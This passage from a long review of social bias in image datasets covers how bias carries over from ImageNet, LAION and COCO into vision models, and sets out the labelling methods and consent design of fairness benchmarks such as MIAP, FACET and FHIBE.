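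Models trained on the same dataset can even have opposite biases, so a count of the people in its photographs is not enough to predict the direction of a model's bias. Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, compared newer models on the skin-tone test. ViT-MAE associated light skin with pleasantness (0.96), while ViT-MSN, trained on the same dataset, associated dark skin with it (−1.09).

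Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, showed faces to three classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet images and compared their internal responses by age, race and gender. The responses differed most by age, especially for children under three and people over 70. The networks evidently responded differently to these two groups even though ImageNet has few faces of either, and wrinkles and round faces may be enough to explain this.

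However, a network that responds differently to old and young faces does not necessarily do worse on either. Krug and Stober trained simple classifiers to predict age, race and gender from the network's responses, and these classifiers worked poorly on new faces. They have not yet tested networks trained on other datasets, so the pattern may not be specific to ImageNet.

### Planting a bias and fine-tuning the model

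Most developers never see these associations, because they fine-tune the network for their own task. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning removes a bias, starting with one they had introduced themselves. They added a small yellow square to some of the challenge set's dog pictures, trained a network on the modified set, and fine-tuned it on pictures without squares. Adding the square to a new picture still made the fine-tuned network more likely to mislabel it.

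This can happen, for example, in a model that multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. During fine-tuning, each picture changes a weight in proportion to how strongly the matching feature appears in it, so a weight stays the same if its feature never appears in the new pictures. If the weight for "yellow square" starts at 3 and no new picture contains a yellow square, the weight is still 3 at the end.

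The effect was weaker when Salman and colleagues retrained all the weights than when they froze most of them. Adding squares at random to the new pictures, so that the square no longer predicted anything, removed the bias only when they retrained all the weights.

They next tested a bias about people using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 portraits in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other portraits in which gender and age were unrelated. Afterward, it was still more likely to call men old and women young than a network first trained on balanced portraits. This held even when they retrained all the weights and used equal numbers of men and women.

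Salman and colleagues' last experiment used unmodified ImageNet. A network trained on the challenge set tends to answer "chainlink fence" whenever a picture has a chain-like pattern. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and laid a chain pattern over the test pictures. The network's answers shifted heavily towards one category. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected. Some of ImageNet's real quirks therefore survive fine-tuning, but the ones tested involved fences, tennis balls and hats rather than groups of people.

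### Correcting the bias with new pictures

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) asked how much a developer would have to change to remove an inherited bias. They also used CelebA. They trained one network to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three others on less gendered tasks. They then fine-tuned all four, without freezing any weights, on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 attributes, such as earrings or blond hair.

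The researchers measured bias by false alarms, for example how much more often a network wrongly reported earrings on women than on men. The gendered network did worse than all three others on four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. More data reduced the difference, and with about 512 pictures for earrings, or 4,096 for bags under the eyes, the choice of starting network no longer mattered.

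They also tried changing the mix of pictures. In one test, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. The table shows the results for a network called MoCo when they raised that share in the fine-tuning pictures but kept the test pictures the same. The accuracy score is the chance that the network ranks a random face with bags above a random face without them.

| Women among people with bags (%) | Accuracy score | False alarms, women minus men (points) |
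|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | −46 |
| 30 | 0.88 | −27 |
| 40 | 0.85 | −5 |

Moving ten points towards balance cut the gap by about 40% without reducing accuracy. Doing this in practice would require a developer to find more pictures of women with bags under their eyes. Giving more weight to the existing pictures reduced the gap less, from 45 points to 34.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied the effect of gaps in pretraining data, which is closer to the shortages that the audits found. They fine-tuned networks to recognize 15 household objects using 128 pictures, 90% of them from COCO, a collection mostly from richer countries, and 10% from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet got 8.4% of the Dollar Street test pictures right, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on the more varied GeoDE. When they doubled Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13 more photographs, the ImageNet network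 reached 21.7%, a larger gain than the one from pretraining on GeoDE instead.

These accuracies are strangely low, since the networks could give five answers and five random guesses among 15 objects would be right a third of the time. Either the networks were choosing among many more labels or they had barely learned the task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a working system would perform.

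### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that bias can persist after fine-tuning, and that retraining every weight on well-chosen pictures can weaken it. They differ on whether balanced pictures are enough. Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more lasting bias because they froze most of the weights. That explains the results with yellow squares but not those with portraits, where the bias persisted after full retraining on 10,000 balanced pictures.

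The difference probably has more to do with the task. In the portrait experiment, Salman and colleagues had the network classify faces as old or not, both before and after fine-tuning. The network already did this fairly well, so fine-tuning didn't need to change it much. MoCo had never learned to detect bags under the eyes and had to learn the task from the new pictures. The studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues tested whether any bias remained, while Wang and Russakovsky measured how much a correction reduced it.

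Fine-tuning an ImageNet network is usually more like the second case, since the new task is rarely one of the original 1,000 categories. A developer with a few thousand suitable pictures can probably correct much of an inherited gender bias, but must know it exists and have gender labels to measure it. There is much less protection against the bias when a developer has only 100 pictures and freezes most of the network.

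Research on newer models has not settled the matter. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relation between bias before and after adaptation in 29 versions of CLIP. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), however, links the bias of such models to their pretraining data.

### Which links have experiments behind them

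To show that the mix of people in a dataset causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the mix and retrain the model. Brinkmann and colleagues came closest to doing this for ImageNet. They used an image generator to turn men into women and women into men in challenge-set pictures, producing 159,393 new images. They then trained two models from scratch, with and without these images.

The association of men with careers fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in one model and rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in the other. Changing the pictures had a modest effect in at least one case. The second model also became much worse at recognising objects, so the generated images may have caused other problems.

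| Claimed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A deliberately biased pretraining set can bias a fine-tuned model | Shown by experiment |
| ImageNet's own visual shortcuts can survive fine-tuning | Shown by experiment, for objects |
| Adding gender-swapped pictures weakens the association of men with careers | Tested, with mixed results |
| Scarcity in other categories makes Black players typical of "basketball" | Inferred |
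| The way ImageNet portrays people causes the racial associations in iGPT and SimCLRv2 | Inferred |
| The shortage of women or older people makes fine-tuned systems less accurate for them | Apparently untested |

The last row matters most to someone using such a system. Testing it would mean training networks on versions of the challenge set with different shares of faces over 60, such as 2%, 10% and 18%, fine-tuning them for a task that involves people, and comparing the errors by age. *PASS*, a 2021 replacement for ImageNet that contains no people, would allow another comparison, since a network pretrained on it can't have learned anything from how ImageNet portrays people.

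### Who still starts from ImageNet

ImageNet pretraining remains common in specialised fields where labelled pictures are scarce. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found that ImageNet pretraining beat Meta's DINOv3 at detecting defects in X-ray images, though DINOv3 did better on several colour-image tasks once all the weights were retrained. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) used weights from full ImageNet as one of three starting points for models that read chest X-rays.

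Some of this use may be habit. *USB Gym* (November 2026) compared ultrasound networks that started from weights trained on the ImageNet challenge set with identical networks trained from scratch. It detected no improvement in the final positioning error, though the tests were too small to rule one out.

A system that reads chest X-rays could do worse for some groups of patients, a risk that doesn't arise when a system looks for cracks in castings. Even for X-rays, the hospital's own training images probably matter more than ImageNet's photographs of anglers and brides, which look very different from X-rays.

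No one seems to have counted how many current systems start from ImageNet. Image generators and chatbots that handle pictures often build instead on CLIP and similar models, which are trained on much larger collections of web images. For those systems, the people shown in these collections matter more than the people in ImageNet.

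## The LAION web-image collections, audited in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned pictures that it never released, so outsiders can't count the people in them. They can instead examine LAION-400M and LAION-5B, public collections that the community project LAION built so that others could train models like CLIP. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the LAION family as the most common choice for this purpose. The image generator Stable Diffusion was also trained on parts of LAION-5B.

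### Captions instead of nouns

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they built the first collection:

1. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with alt-text. This is a description that a website can attach to a picture, for example so that software can read it aloud to a blind visitor.
2. They dropped duplicates, very small picture files and texts of fewer than five characters.
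3. CLIP turned each picture and each text into a list of numbers. They kept a pair if the cosine similarity of its two lists was at least 0.3.

This left 413 million pairs. The team chose the cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples, but does not describe having people check individual pairs.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the second collection, which used a lower cut-off of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else. The team started with about 50 billion pictures and kept 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages, and the rest have text too short or garbled to assign to a language.

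| | ImageNet | LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of English nouns | Web pictures that already had a caption |
| Source of the label | The noun used as a search query | The caption |
| Who or what checked the label | Several paid workers per picture | CLIP |
| Candidates kept | About 9% | About 12% |
| What users download | Pictures | Links to pictures |

Both methods start with a picture that already has a label, and the check only confirms or rejects that label. But LAION's makers never chose a list of categories, so captions can describe people in any terms, and there was no equivalent of ImageNet's person subtree to clean up.

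CLIP's own associations can affect whose pictures pass the filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that CLIP gives a picture of a male doctor captioned "doctor" a similarity of 0.29 and a similar picture of a female doctor 0.27. A cut-off of 0.28 would then keep only the man's picture. A hesitant voter could have kept a picture of a male nurse out of ImageNet in a similar way. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with CLIP introduces the model's biases, and they recommend the collection for academic research only.

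*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured what such a filter removes from CommonPool, whose makers used a similar method. The filter was more likely to drop data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were scarce even before filtering. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on LAION's own candidates, most of which the project discarded.

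### Labelling 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published in October 2025, covers nearly the whole of the smaller collection. A team from Munich, Paris and Berkeley had downloaded 375,689,394 of its pictures in September 2022, or about 91%. The team labelled gender in four steps:

1. A detector called YOLO11 drew a box around every person it found, about 277 million in all.
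2. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because in a test even the better of two models labelled gender unreliably below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107,545,236 pictures.
3. Three models that answer questions about pictures labelled 3 million of the boxes "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The team selected 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label, mostly ones where all three models agreed.
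4. The team trained a smaller, faster model on these examples and used it to label every box.

"Mixed" is for boxes that contain both men and women, and "unclear" is for boxes with no visible person or no clear sign of gender. The earlier automated audits of ImageNet used face detection. YOLO11 detects whole people, so it can also find someone facing away from the camera.

For race and ethnicity, the team used seven groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. It searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes per group from the matching pictures. It then kept a box as a training example only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested. All three matched the caption for 33.5% of the boxes in the Black sample but only 2.7% in the Latino sample. The final model was therefore trained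 on people who look typical of their group by other models' standards, and it may be less accurate for everyone else.

### How good the labels are

The gender model scored 97.2% on a test set, but that set came from the same selection of boxes, most of which were easy for all three models. It scored 95% and 90% on two other collections that people had labeled. The team suspects that about 10% of the labels in the second collection are wrong.

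Two people also labelled 648 pictures by hand. The model never labelled someone male whom the two people had labelled female, or the reverse. The disagreements were about when to choose "unclear". The model sometimes inferred a gender from the clothes of a mostly hidden person, where a human chose "unclear".

Race was much harder to label. Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.638 between the model and a human and 0.654 between the two humans. A better model could hardly increase agreement, because people often disagree about a stranger's race.

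The detector also makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 pictures, it drew a box around something that wasn't a person in 10% and missed someone in 7.5%. The team found no consistent gap in detection between groups. YOLO11 detected men slightly more often than women in one test collection and slightly less often in another.

### Who is in LAION-400M

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Women make up about 45% of the boxes that show a single gender, close to the corrected estimate for ImageNet's challenge set, which is about 300 times smaller.

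More than half of the boxes were labeled unclear for race or ethnicity. White is the largest group at about 28% of all boxes, four times the size of the next largest, Black. White people make up at least 56% of the boxes that remain when the unclear ones are excluded. Since the unclear boxes could show people of any group, the true White share of all boxes could in principle be anywhere from 28% to almost 80%.

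The team thinks its count understates the share of White people, because in tests the model labelled White people "unclear" more often than members of other groups. But it also found that the model's scores for "Black" and "unclear" tend to rise together across the whole collection, which could mean that the unclear boxes include many Black people. Labelling a few thousand of those boxes by hand would help, though people would find some of them unclear too.

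The team also counted country names in the captions. Among pictures that show a person, the United States (603,457) and India (601,939) are named almost equally often. In ImageNet, the United States supplied more than 20 times as many of the located pictures as India, but that count measures where pictures came from rather than which countries their captions name. Counting country names misses many pictures from places that caption writers take for granted. For example, the caption of a photograph of a barbecue in Ohio probably doesn't mention America.

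### Crime words and hateful captions

To look for harmful associations, the team collected the pictures whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" and "fugitive". It then compared the people in them with the people in the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
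| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. If men are 55% of the people with a clear gender, a rise of 57% takes them to about 86%.

The person pictured may not have committed the crime named in the caption. A picture captioned "murderer" might show a detective, a victim or an actor. The list also includes words with innocent uses, such as "battery" and "poaching". These ambiguities hardly matter for a model like CLIP, which learns from whatever words and pictures appear together, but they matter more for finding out whether websites portray Middle Eastern people as criminals or mostly show them in news reports about war and terrorism.

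Excluding captions with a neutral tone, 33% of captions for pictures of men are negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women. But a model that detects hate speech more often gives high scores to captions for pictures of women, and many of the highest-scoring captions are sexual.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, had used the same detection software to test whether hateful text becomes more common as a collection grows. They ran it on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It rated 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-5B captions as probably hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone.

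That is an increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues give a deliberately cautious figure of 12%, which compares the top of the error range for the small collection with the bottom of the range for the large one. Across 2.32 billion pairs, 0.344% is about 8 million captions.

The software's scores do show an increase, but dataset size may not be the cause. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION had also loosened its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 and may have drawn on worse parts of the web. Separating these explanations would require applying the same cut-off to both collections. The scores themselves are also debatable. For example, the software rated a political headline about illegal immigrants and taxes 0.90 for hatefulness.

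*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) also tested models trained on the two collections, having them match portraits with one of eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal". With the larger collection, the tendency to choose "criminal" doubled for Black women and rose fivefold for Black men. Birhane's group tested 14 models in a 2024 follow-up. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, the larger collection made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men criminals, and some smaller models less likely to.

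LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after an investigator identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Because nearly every person was labelled, the Munich-led team could measure how closely a model's gender bias follows its training data. It used words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", mostly from the list Guilbeault and colleagues had used for their image searches. For each of the 2,261 words on that list that appear in at least 100 captions, the team compared two numbers.

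The first describes the data. The team found the captions containing the word, kept those whose pictures show only men or only women, and calculated how strongly the word is associated with women.

The second describes the model. For CLIP, it is the same kind of score Steed and Caliskan used for ImageNet models, here comparing the word's similarity to pictures of women with its similarity to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, it is the share of women in about 100 pictures the model generates of, say, a sailor.

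The team then plotted one number against the other and drew the straight line that fits best. The measure of fit, R², is the proportion of the variation in the model's bias that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An invented example with four words shows how it works.

| Word | Women in the data (%) | Women in generated pictures (%) | The line's prediction (%) |
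|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 40 | 22 |
| Teacher | 60 | 20 | 38 |
| Dancer | 80 | 60 | 54 |

The line misses the generated shares by 6, 18, 18 and 6 points, and the squares of these errors add up to 720. The generated shares differ from their 30% average by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 2,000. R² is therefore 1 − 720 / 2,000, or 0.64.

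This is the actual result for one version of Stable Diffusion, and the other version scored 0.63. For CLIP, R² was 0.71 when the team measured bias with pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other sources. The team's summary is that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

R² describes differences between words, not the overall amount of bias. In the example, women make up half of the people in the data on average but only 30% of those in the generated pictures. This gap lowers the line but doesn't reduce R². Something similar may happen in practice, since the team notes that for many words, the pictures in the data mostly show women but Stable Diffusion still generates mostly men.

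The fit also does not prove that the pictures in LAION-400M caused the bias. The versions of Stable Diffusion in the test were trained on parts of LAION-5B, but statistics from LAION-400M predict their bias about as well as they predict CLIP's. The team expected this because the two collections are so similar. The statistics therefore partly reflect the web in general, and any large web collection with the same stereotypes might predict the models' bias nearly as well. As with ImageNet, only retraining a model on changed pictures could show whether the pictures caused the bias.

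The variation that the line doesn't explain is equally hard to interpret. The models may exaggerate some stereotypes or pick them up indirectly from related words, but noise also lowers R². With 100 generated pictures per word, a share near 50% can be off by ten points by chance. Curves fitted better than the straight line but raised R² by only one to three points.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence of a link than anyone has for ImageNet, where no one has compared a count of people with a model's bias across thousands of categories. The evidence applies only to gender. The team's analysis for race gave no clear result because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White.

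### A sample of faces from LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar published the second audit, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, in June 2026. It covers the larger collection and adds age and facial expression. They drew about a million links from the 2024 release, half from the English part and half from the part in other languages. Only 464,161 still led to the right picture. A face detector found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels.

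Two annotator models, FairFace and DeepFace, each labelled the age, gender and race of every face, so any difference between their results must come from the models.

| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 57% to 61% | Over 70% |
| Most common ages | 20–39, mostly 20–29 | 20–39, more in 30–39 |
| Largest racial group | White, 50% to 60% | White, 50% to 60% |
| Asian and Middle Eastern faces | More Middle Eastern, fewer Asian | Fewer Middle Eastern, more Asian |

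The models' gender labels must differ for at least 9% of the faces in one or both parts of the collection. DeepFace is more likely to be wrong, given how often it has labelled women as men in other tests. Black women were also scarcer than expected in DeepFace's labels, but slightly more common than expected in FairFace's. That shortage may be a DeepFace error, since gender classifiers have long made more errors on darker-skinned women.

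Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only chance variation from random sampling. The gap between the two models is about 20 times larger than that. More than half of the links had also failed, which could have changed the mix of people in ways the margin of error does not account for.

They compare the share of each of six racial groups with an equal share of about 16%. By that baseline, Black, Indian and Latino people are under-represented. The shortage of Indian faces would be slightly larger if measured against India's share of the world's population.

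Adding languages did little to diversify the faces. The part in other languages shows somewhat older people and a slightly wider racial mix than the English part, but even more men. Its five most common languages are Russian, French, German, Spanish and Chinese, so many of its pictures presumably come from Europe.

### Angry men and young women

To measure how strongly two attributes go together, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use a statistic called Ducher's Z. When a combination is more common than chance would produce, the formula is:

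Z = (b − g × y) / (m − g × y)

Here g is the share of faces that belong to a group, such as men; y is the share that show an expression, such as anger; and b is the share that do both. If group and expression were unrelated, b would equal g × y. The largest possible value of b is m, the smaller of g and y.

For example, a set of 100 faces might include 60 men and 10 angry faces. If anger were unrelated to gender, six of the angry faces would be men. If eight are men, Z is (0.08 − 0.06) / (0.10 − 0.06), or 0.5, halfway between no relation and the strongest one possible. When a combination is rarer than chance would produce, the formula divides by the largest possible shortage instead, and Z falls between 0 and −1.

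With FairFace's labels, Z for men and anger was 0.42. If men are 60% of all faces, that score means they are about 77% of the angry ones. Z for women and happiness was 0.19. Z for women and Middle Eastern people was −0.32, so Middle Eastern women appeared about a third less often than expected from the shares of women and of Middle Eastern people.

The result about anger depends on a third model, Emo-AffectNet, which correctly classifies about 66% of the images in its own test set. If it was trained on pictures in which men look angry more often than women, it may label men's neutral faces as angry. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues redrew their sample 1,000 times and got nearly the same Z, but resampling can't reveal errors in the labels because every redrawn sample uses the same ones.

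The pattern for age and gender is more convincing, because it appears in both annotator models' labels. Young women and older men are more common than expected, while older women and young men are scarce. The shift occurs at about age 30 in FairFace's labels and about 40 in DeepFace's. The CLIP filter may have contributed, since Hong and colleagues found that it tended to drop data about older women and younger men. It can't be the only cause, because women also appeared younger than men in ImageNet, which wasn't filtered with CLIP.

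### Why the two audits give different numbers

The share of men is 42% in the first audit and at least 57% in the second. Most of that gap arises because the first audit's model had "unclear" and "mixed" as possible labels, whereas FairFace and DeepFace classify every face as male or female.

| | *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* | *Unmasking LAION-5B* |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures searched | 375,689,394 | 464,161 |
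| What the detector found | Whole people | Faces |
| Smallest size kept | 30 pixels on the shorter side | 48 by 48 pixels |
| People labelled per 100 pictures | 53 | 17 |
| Men, of those labelled male or female | 55% | 57% to 61%, or over 70% |
| White, of those with a racial label | At least 56% | 50% to 60% |

On the same basis, the first audit and FairFace differ by only 2 to 6 points on gender, and DeepFace's figure is the outlier. The remaining difference between the first two could come from the collections, the accuracy of the models or the people each audit left out. The second audit labelled a third as many people per picture as the first, so it probably missed most people who were far away or facing away.

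The agreement on race is less reliable than it appears. The first audit's 56% excludes the half of people whose race its model couldn't classify, while FairFace and DeepFace assigned a race to every face, even in doubtful cases. Neither audit used self-reported race, and the second had no human labels of its own.

### A count by people, on COCO

If models' errors produced the surplus of men, human labellers should find a more even split. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) studied COCO, a dataset that researchers often use to train image-captioning programs. They selected the 28,315 people in its 2014 validation pictures who appeared large enough to judge. Three workers labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, and the majority decided.

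The workers labelled 47.4% of the people male and 23.7% female, and were unsure about another 26.6%. Of the people with a gender label, one in three was labelled female, a smaller share than in the first LAION audit or in FairFace's count. The COCO figures show that a large surplus of men can appear even when human workers, not a classifier, label gender. They can't be used to correct LAION's figures, because the two datasets contain different pictures.

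By skin colour, 61.0% of the people had lighter skin (types I to III) and 8.1% had darker skin (types IV to VI). Only 226 of the 15,762 pictures showed darker-skinned women.

Most of the workers were white and most were men. To test whether this mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had labelled the same person. Pairs of the same race differed by 0.87 of a skin type on average and pairs of different races by 0.86, so the workers' race made no visible difference. Both gaps are nearly a whole skin type, so the judgements were imprecise even though Zhao and colleagues had screened the workers with test pictures.

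Zhao and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, which infers gender from words like "man" and "woman" in the captions. It correctly labeled only 3,591 of the 10,780 pictures that the workers could label. People hired to describe the pictures wrote COCO's captions, but alt-text on the web is often a product name or a string of search terms, so an audit of LAION that relied on captions alone would probably label an even smaller share correctly.

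## Datasets in which the people pictured describe themselves

When two workers judged the skin type of the same person in a COCO photograph, their answers differed on average by nearly one whole type. The people pictured might have resolved such disagreements, but COCO's makers took the photographs from the web and had no way to ask them. In November 2025 Sony AI, a research arm of the electronics company, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), whose subjects sent in photographs of themselves, were paid and filled in most of the labels. Developers can use FHIBE to test whether a model works equally well for different people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, a paper in Nature.

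Google and Meta had already tried to get better labels from outsiders, in datasets from 2021 and 2023 that show many more people than FHIBE does.

### The groom without a box

Google's project started from a fault in its Open Images collection. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) explain how people originally got their boxes:

1. An image classifier proposed labels for the photograph, such as "person", "woman" and "suit".
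2. Annotators confirmed or rejected each label.
3. Annotators drew boxes around everything that matched a confirmed label, but used only the most specific labels.

"Person" had four more specific labels: man, woman, boy and girl. If annotators had confirmed "person", "woman" and "suit" for a photograph of a woman with several men, the woman and the suits got boxes, but the men wearing the suits did not. In one wedding picture, the bride has a box but the groom doesn't. In a military picture, the person without a box is a woman in uniform. People who looked neither male nor female could also go without a box.

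A detector trained on these boxes might learn to miss the same people, and an auditor who counted the boxes would get the wrong totals. Under Google's new procedure, annotators box everyone in any picture that has at least one of the five labels before recording each person's apparent gender and age range. The resulting dataset, More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP), covers 100,000 images and about 454,000 people. It still omits people in pictures for which the classifier proposed none of the five labels.

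The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives counts for the adults in MIAP's test images whose age and gender the annotators could judge. About 39% looked predominantly feminine and 61% predominantly masculine, and 4% were in the oldest age group.

### Fifty-two kinds of people

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) presents a Meta dataset of about 32,000 images of 50,000 people. Gustafson and colleagues began with the 1,239 categories in ImageNet's person subtree that remained after the offensive ones were removed, dropped any with fewer than 500 pictures in full ImageNet, and ended up with 52, mostly jobs, sports and pastimes. A model trained on full ImageNet can therefore be tested on FACET without any changes.

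The 165 annotators who passed the training came from seven countries, with 51 in the United States, 40 in the Philippines and four in Taiwan. For each person pictured, three annotators judged skin tone on the ten-shade Monk scale, and each had to pick at least two neighbouring shades. Gustafson and colleagues chose this scale over the Fitzpatrick scale because the latter has little variety at the dark end and has proved unreliable for labelling pictures.

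The annotators perceived 67% of the people as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and could not tell for most of the rest. They judged 5% to be over 65. At least one annotator chose the fourth-lightest shade for 54% of the people, and the darkest shade for 3%. The choice of categories is part of why more people were perceived as male. The largest category, "lawman", has 3,768 people perceived as male and 403 as female.

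Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when they looked female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked male. A standard person detector found 85.0% of people with the lightest skin and 80.4% of those with the darkest when its boxes had to match the annotators' boxes fairly closely. The gap shrank to two points under a looser matching requirement, so the detector usually detected darker-skinned people but drew their boxes less accurately.

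Gustafson and colleagues agree that people should preferably describe themselves. Because they were adding labels to existing photographs, they had to rely on outsiders.

### What FHIBE's participants agreed to

Sony recruited its participants through data vendors, companies that hire online workers for small tasks. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to be adults and answer two of three English questions correctly. They could not live in mainland China, in countries under American sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, presumably because of those states' privacy laws.

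Before people joined, vendors had to warn them that anyone might see their photographs and personal details, and that someone might misuse them for deepfakes, catfishing or politics. Each participant then signed a form agreeing that images of their face and body could be published, and that their data could be transferred to countries with weaker data protection. Sony told the vendors not to reward people for recruiting others, and not to help anyone through the sign-up, because that might make them feel rushed.

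Participants could send up to ten photographs, including old ones. Each picture shows one or two people who consented. In about 10% of the images, Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and had people check the results.

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment was 12 times that. Even so, Sony paid vendors only $10.75 per photograph on average, or about $65 for a typical set of six, and the vendors presumably kept some of it. Pay so far above the local minimum wage could tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, although an independent ethics board approved the project.

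Anyone can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony undertakes to act within 30 days, in these steps:

1. It confirms the person's identity and deletes their pictures and data.
2. Where possible, it puts in a picture of someone with the same pronouns and a similar age and ancestry.
3. It publishes a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, whom the terms of use oblige to delete it.

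Withdrawal cannot undo papers or software already made with the pictures, and Sony does not monitor whether users delete withdrawn pictures. Even so, participants have far more control over their pictures than the people shown in ImageNet do.

### Pronouns, ancestry and a colour chart

Participants gave their age, their pronouns and the regions of the world their ancestors came from, and could choose more than one region. They also picked their natural skin tone from six colours matched to the Fitzpatrick types, then used the same colours to record how their skin looked in each photograph. Other people labelled only what was clearly visible in a picture, such as the outline of an arm or the angle of a head.

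Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns over gender because people usually share their pronouns openly, while publishing someone's gender identity could put them at risk. They chose ancestry over race because countries define race differently, and some, such as France, restrict collecting data on it. They answer the objection that nobody can see a person's pronouns by arguing that nobody can reliably see gender or sex either. They concede that ancestry may not match appearance and that some people do not know theirs.

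Some discrimination depends on how others see a person, so self-description is not always the better measure. It also does little to make skin-tone labels more reliable. When Sony's specialists labelled a sample of 500 photographs, their agreement with the vendors' labels for apparent skin tone was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.8 for body pose. Light and camera settings alter how skin looks in a photograph, whoever judges it. The Fitzpatrick types are also a poor fit for this collection. Its largest skin-tone group is the darkest type, so the scale puts into one category the people among whom Gustafson and colleagues wanted finer distinctions.

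### Who is in the three datasets

FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. The table compares it with the two earlier datasets. The percentages of women exclude people who have no clear label or who use other pronouns. The regional figures for MIAP and FACET are estimates.

| | MIAP | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10,318 |
| Source of gender label | Outsiders | Trained outsiders | The person |
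| Women (%) | 39 | 24 | 46 |
| Images from Africa (%) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 44.7 |
| Images from Europe and North America (%) | 79.0 | 57.5 | 10.4 |

FHIBE over-represents Africa relative to its share of the world's population, which is about 18%. A test set needs a different baseline, because a developer can only measure errors reliably for groups with enough pictures. Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers of images, about 200 each, for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry.

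It missed that target by a wide margin. The next table counts each appearance of a participant in a photograph, 10,941 in all.

| Age | Share (%) | Fitzpatrick type | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55.4 | I (lightest) | 4.9 |
| 30–39 | 22.6 | II | 12.8 |
| 40–49 | 9.4 | III | 17.9 |
| 50–59 | 8.2 | IV | 17.8 |
| 60 and over | 4.4 | V | 17.8 |
| | | VI (darkest) | 28.8 |

People over 60 are scarce in FHIBE, although the project sought them out and paid extra for them. People with ancestry from Oceania account for only 96 appearances. The dataset includes no children, and only 0.3% of its images come from the poorest countries, where fewer people have a suitable camera, an account with a vendor and enough English.

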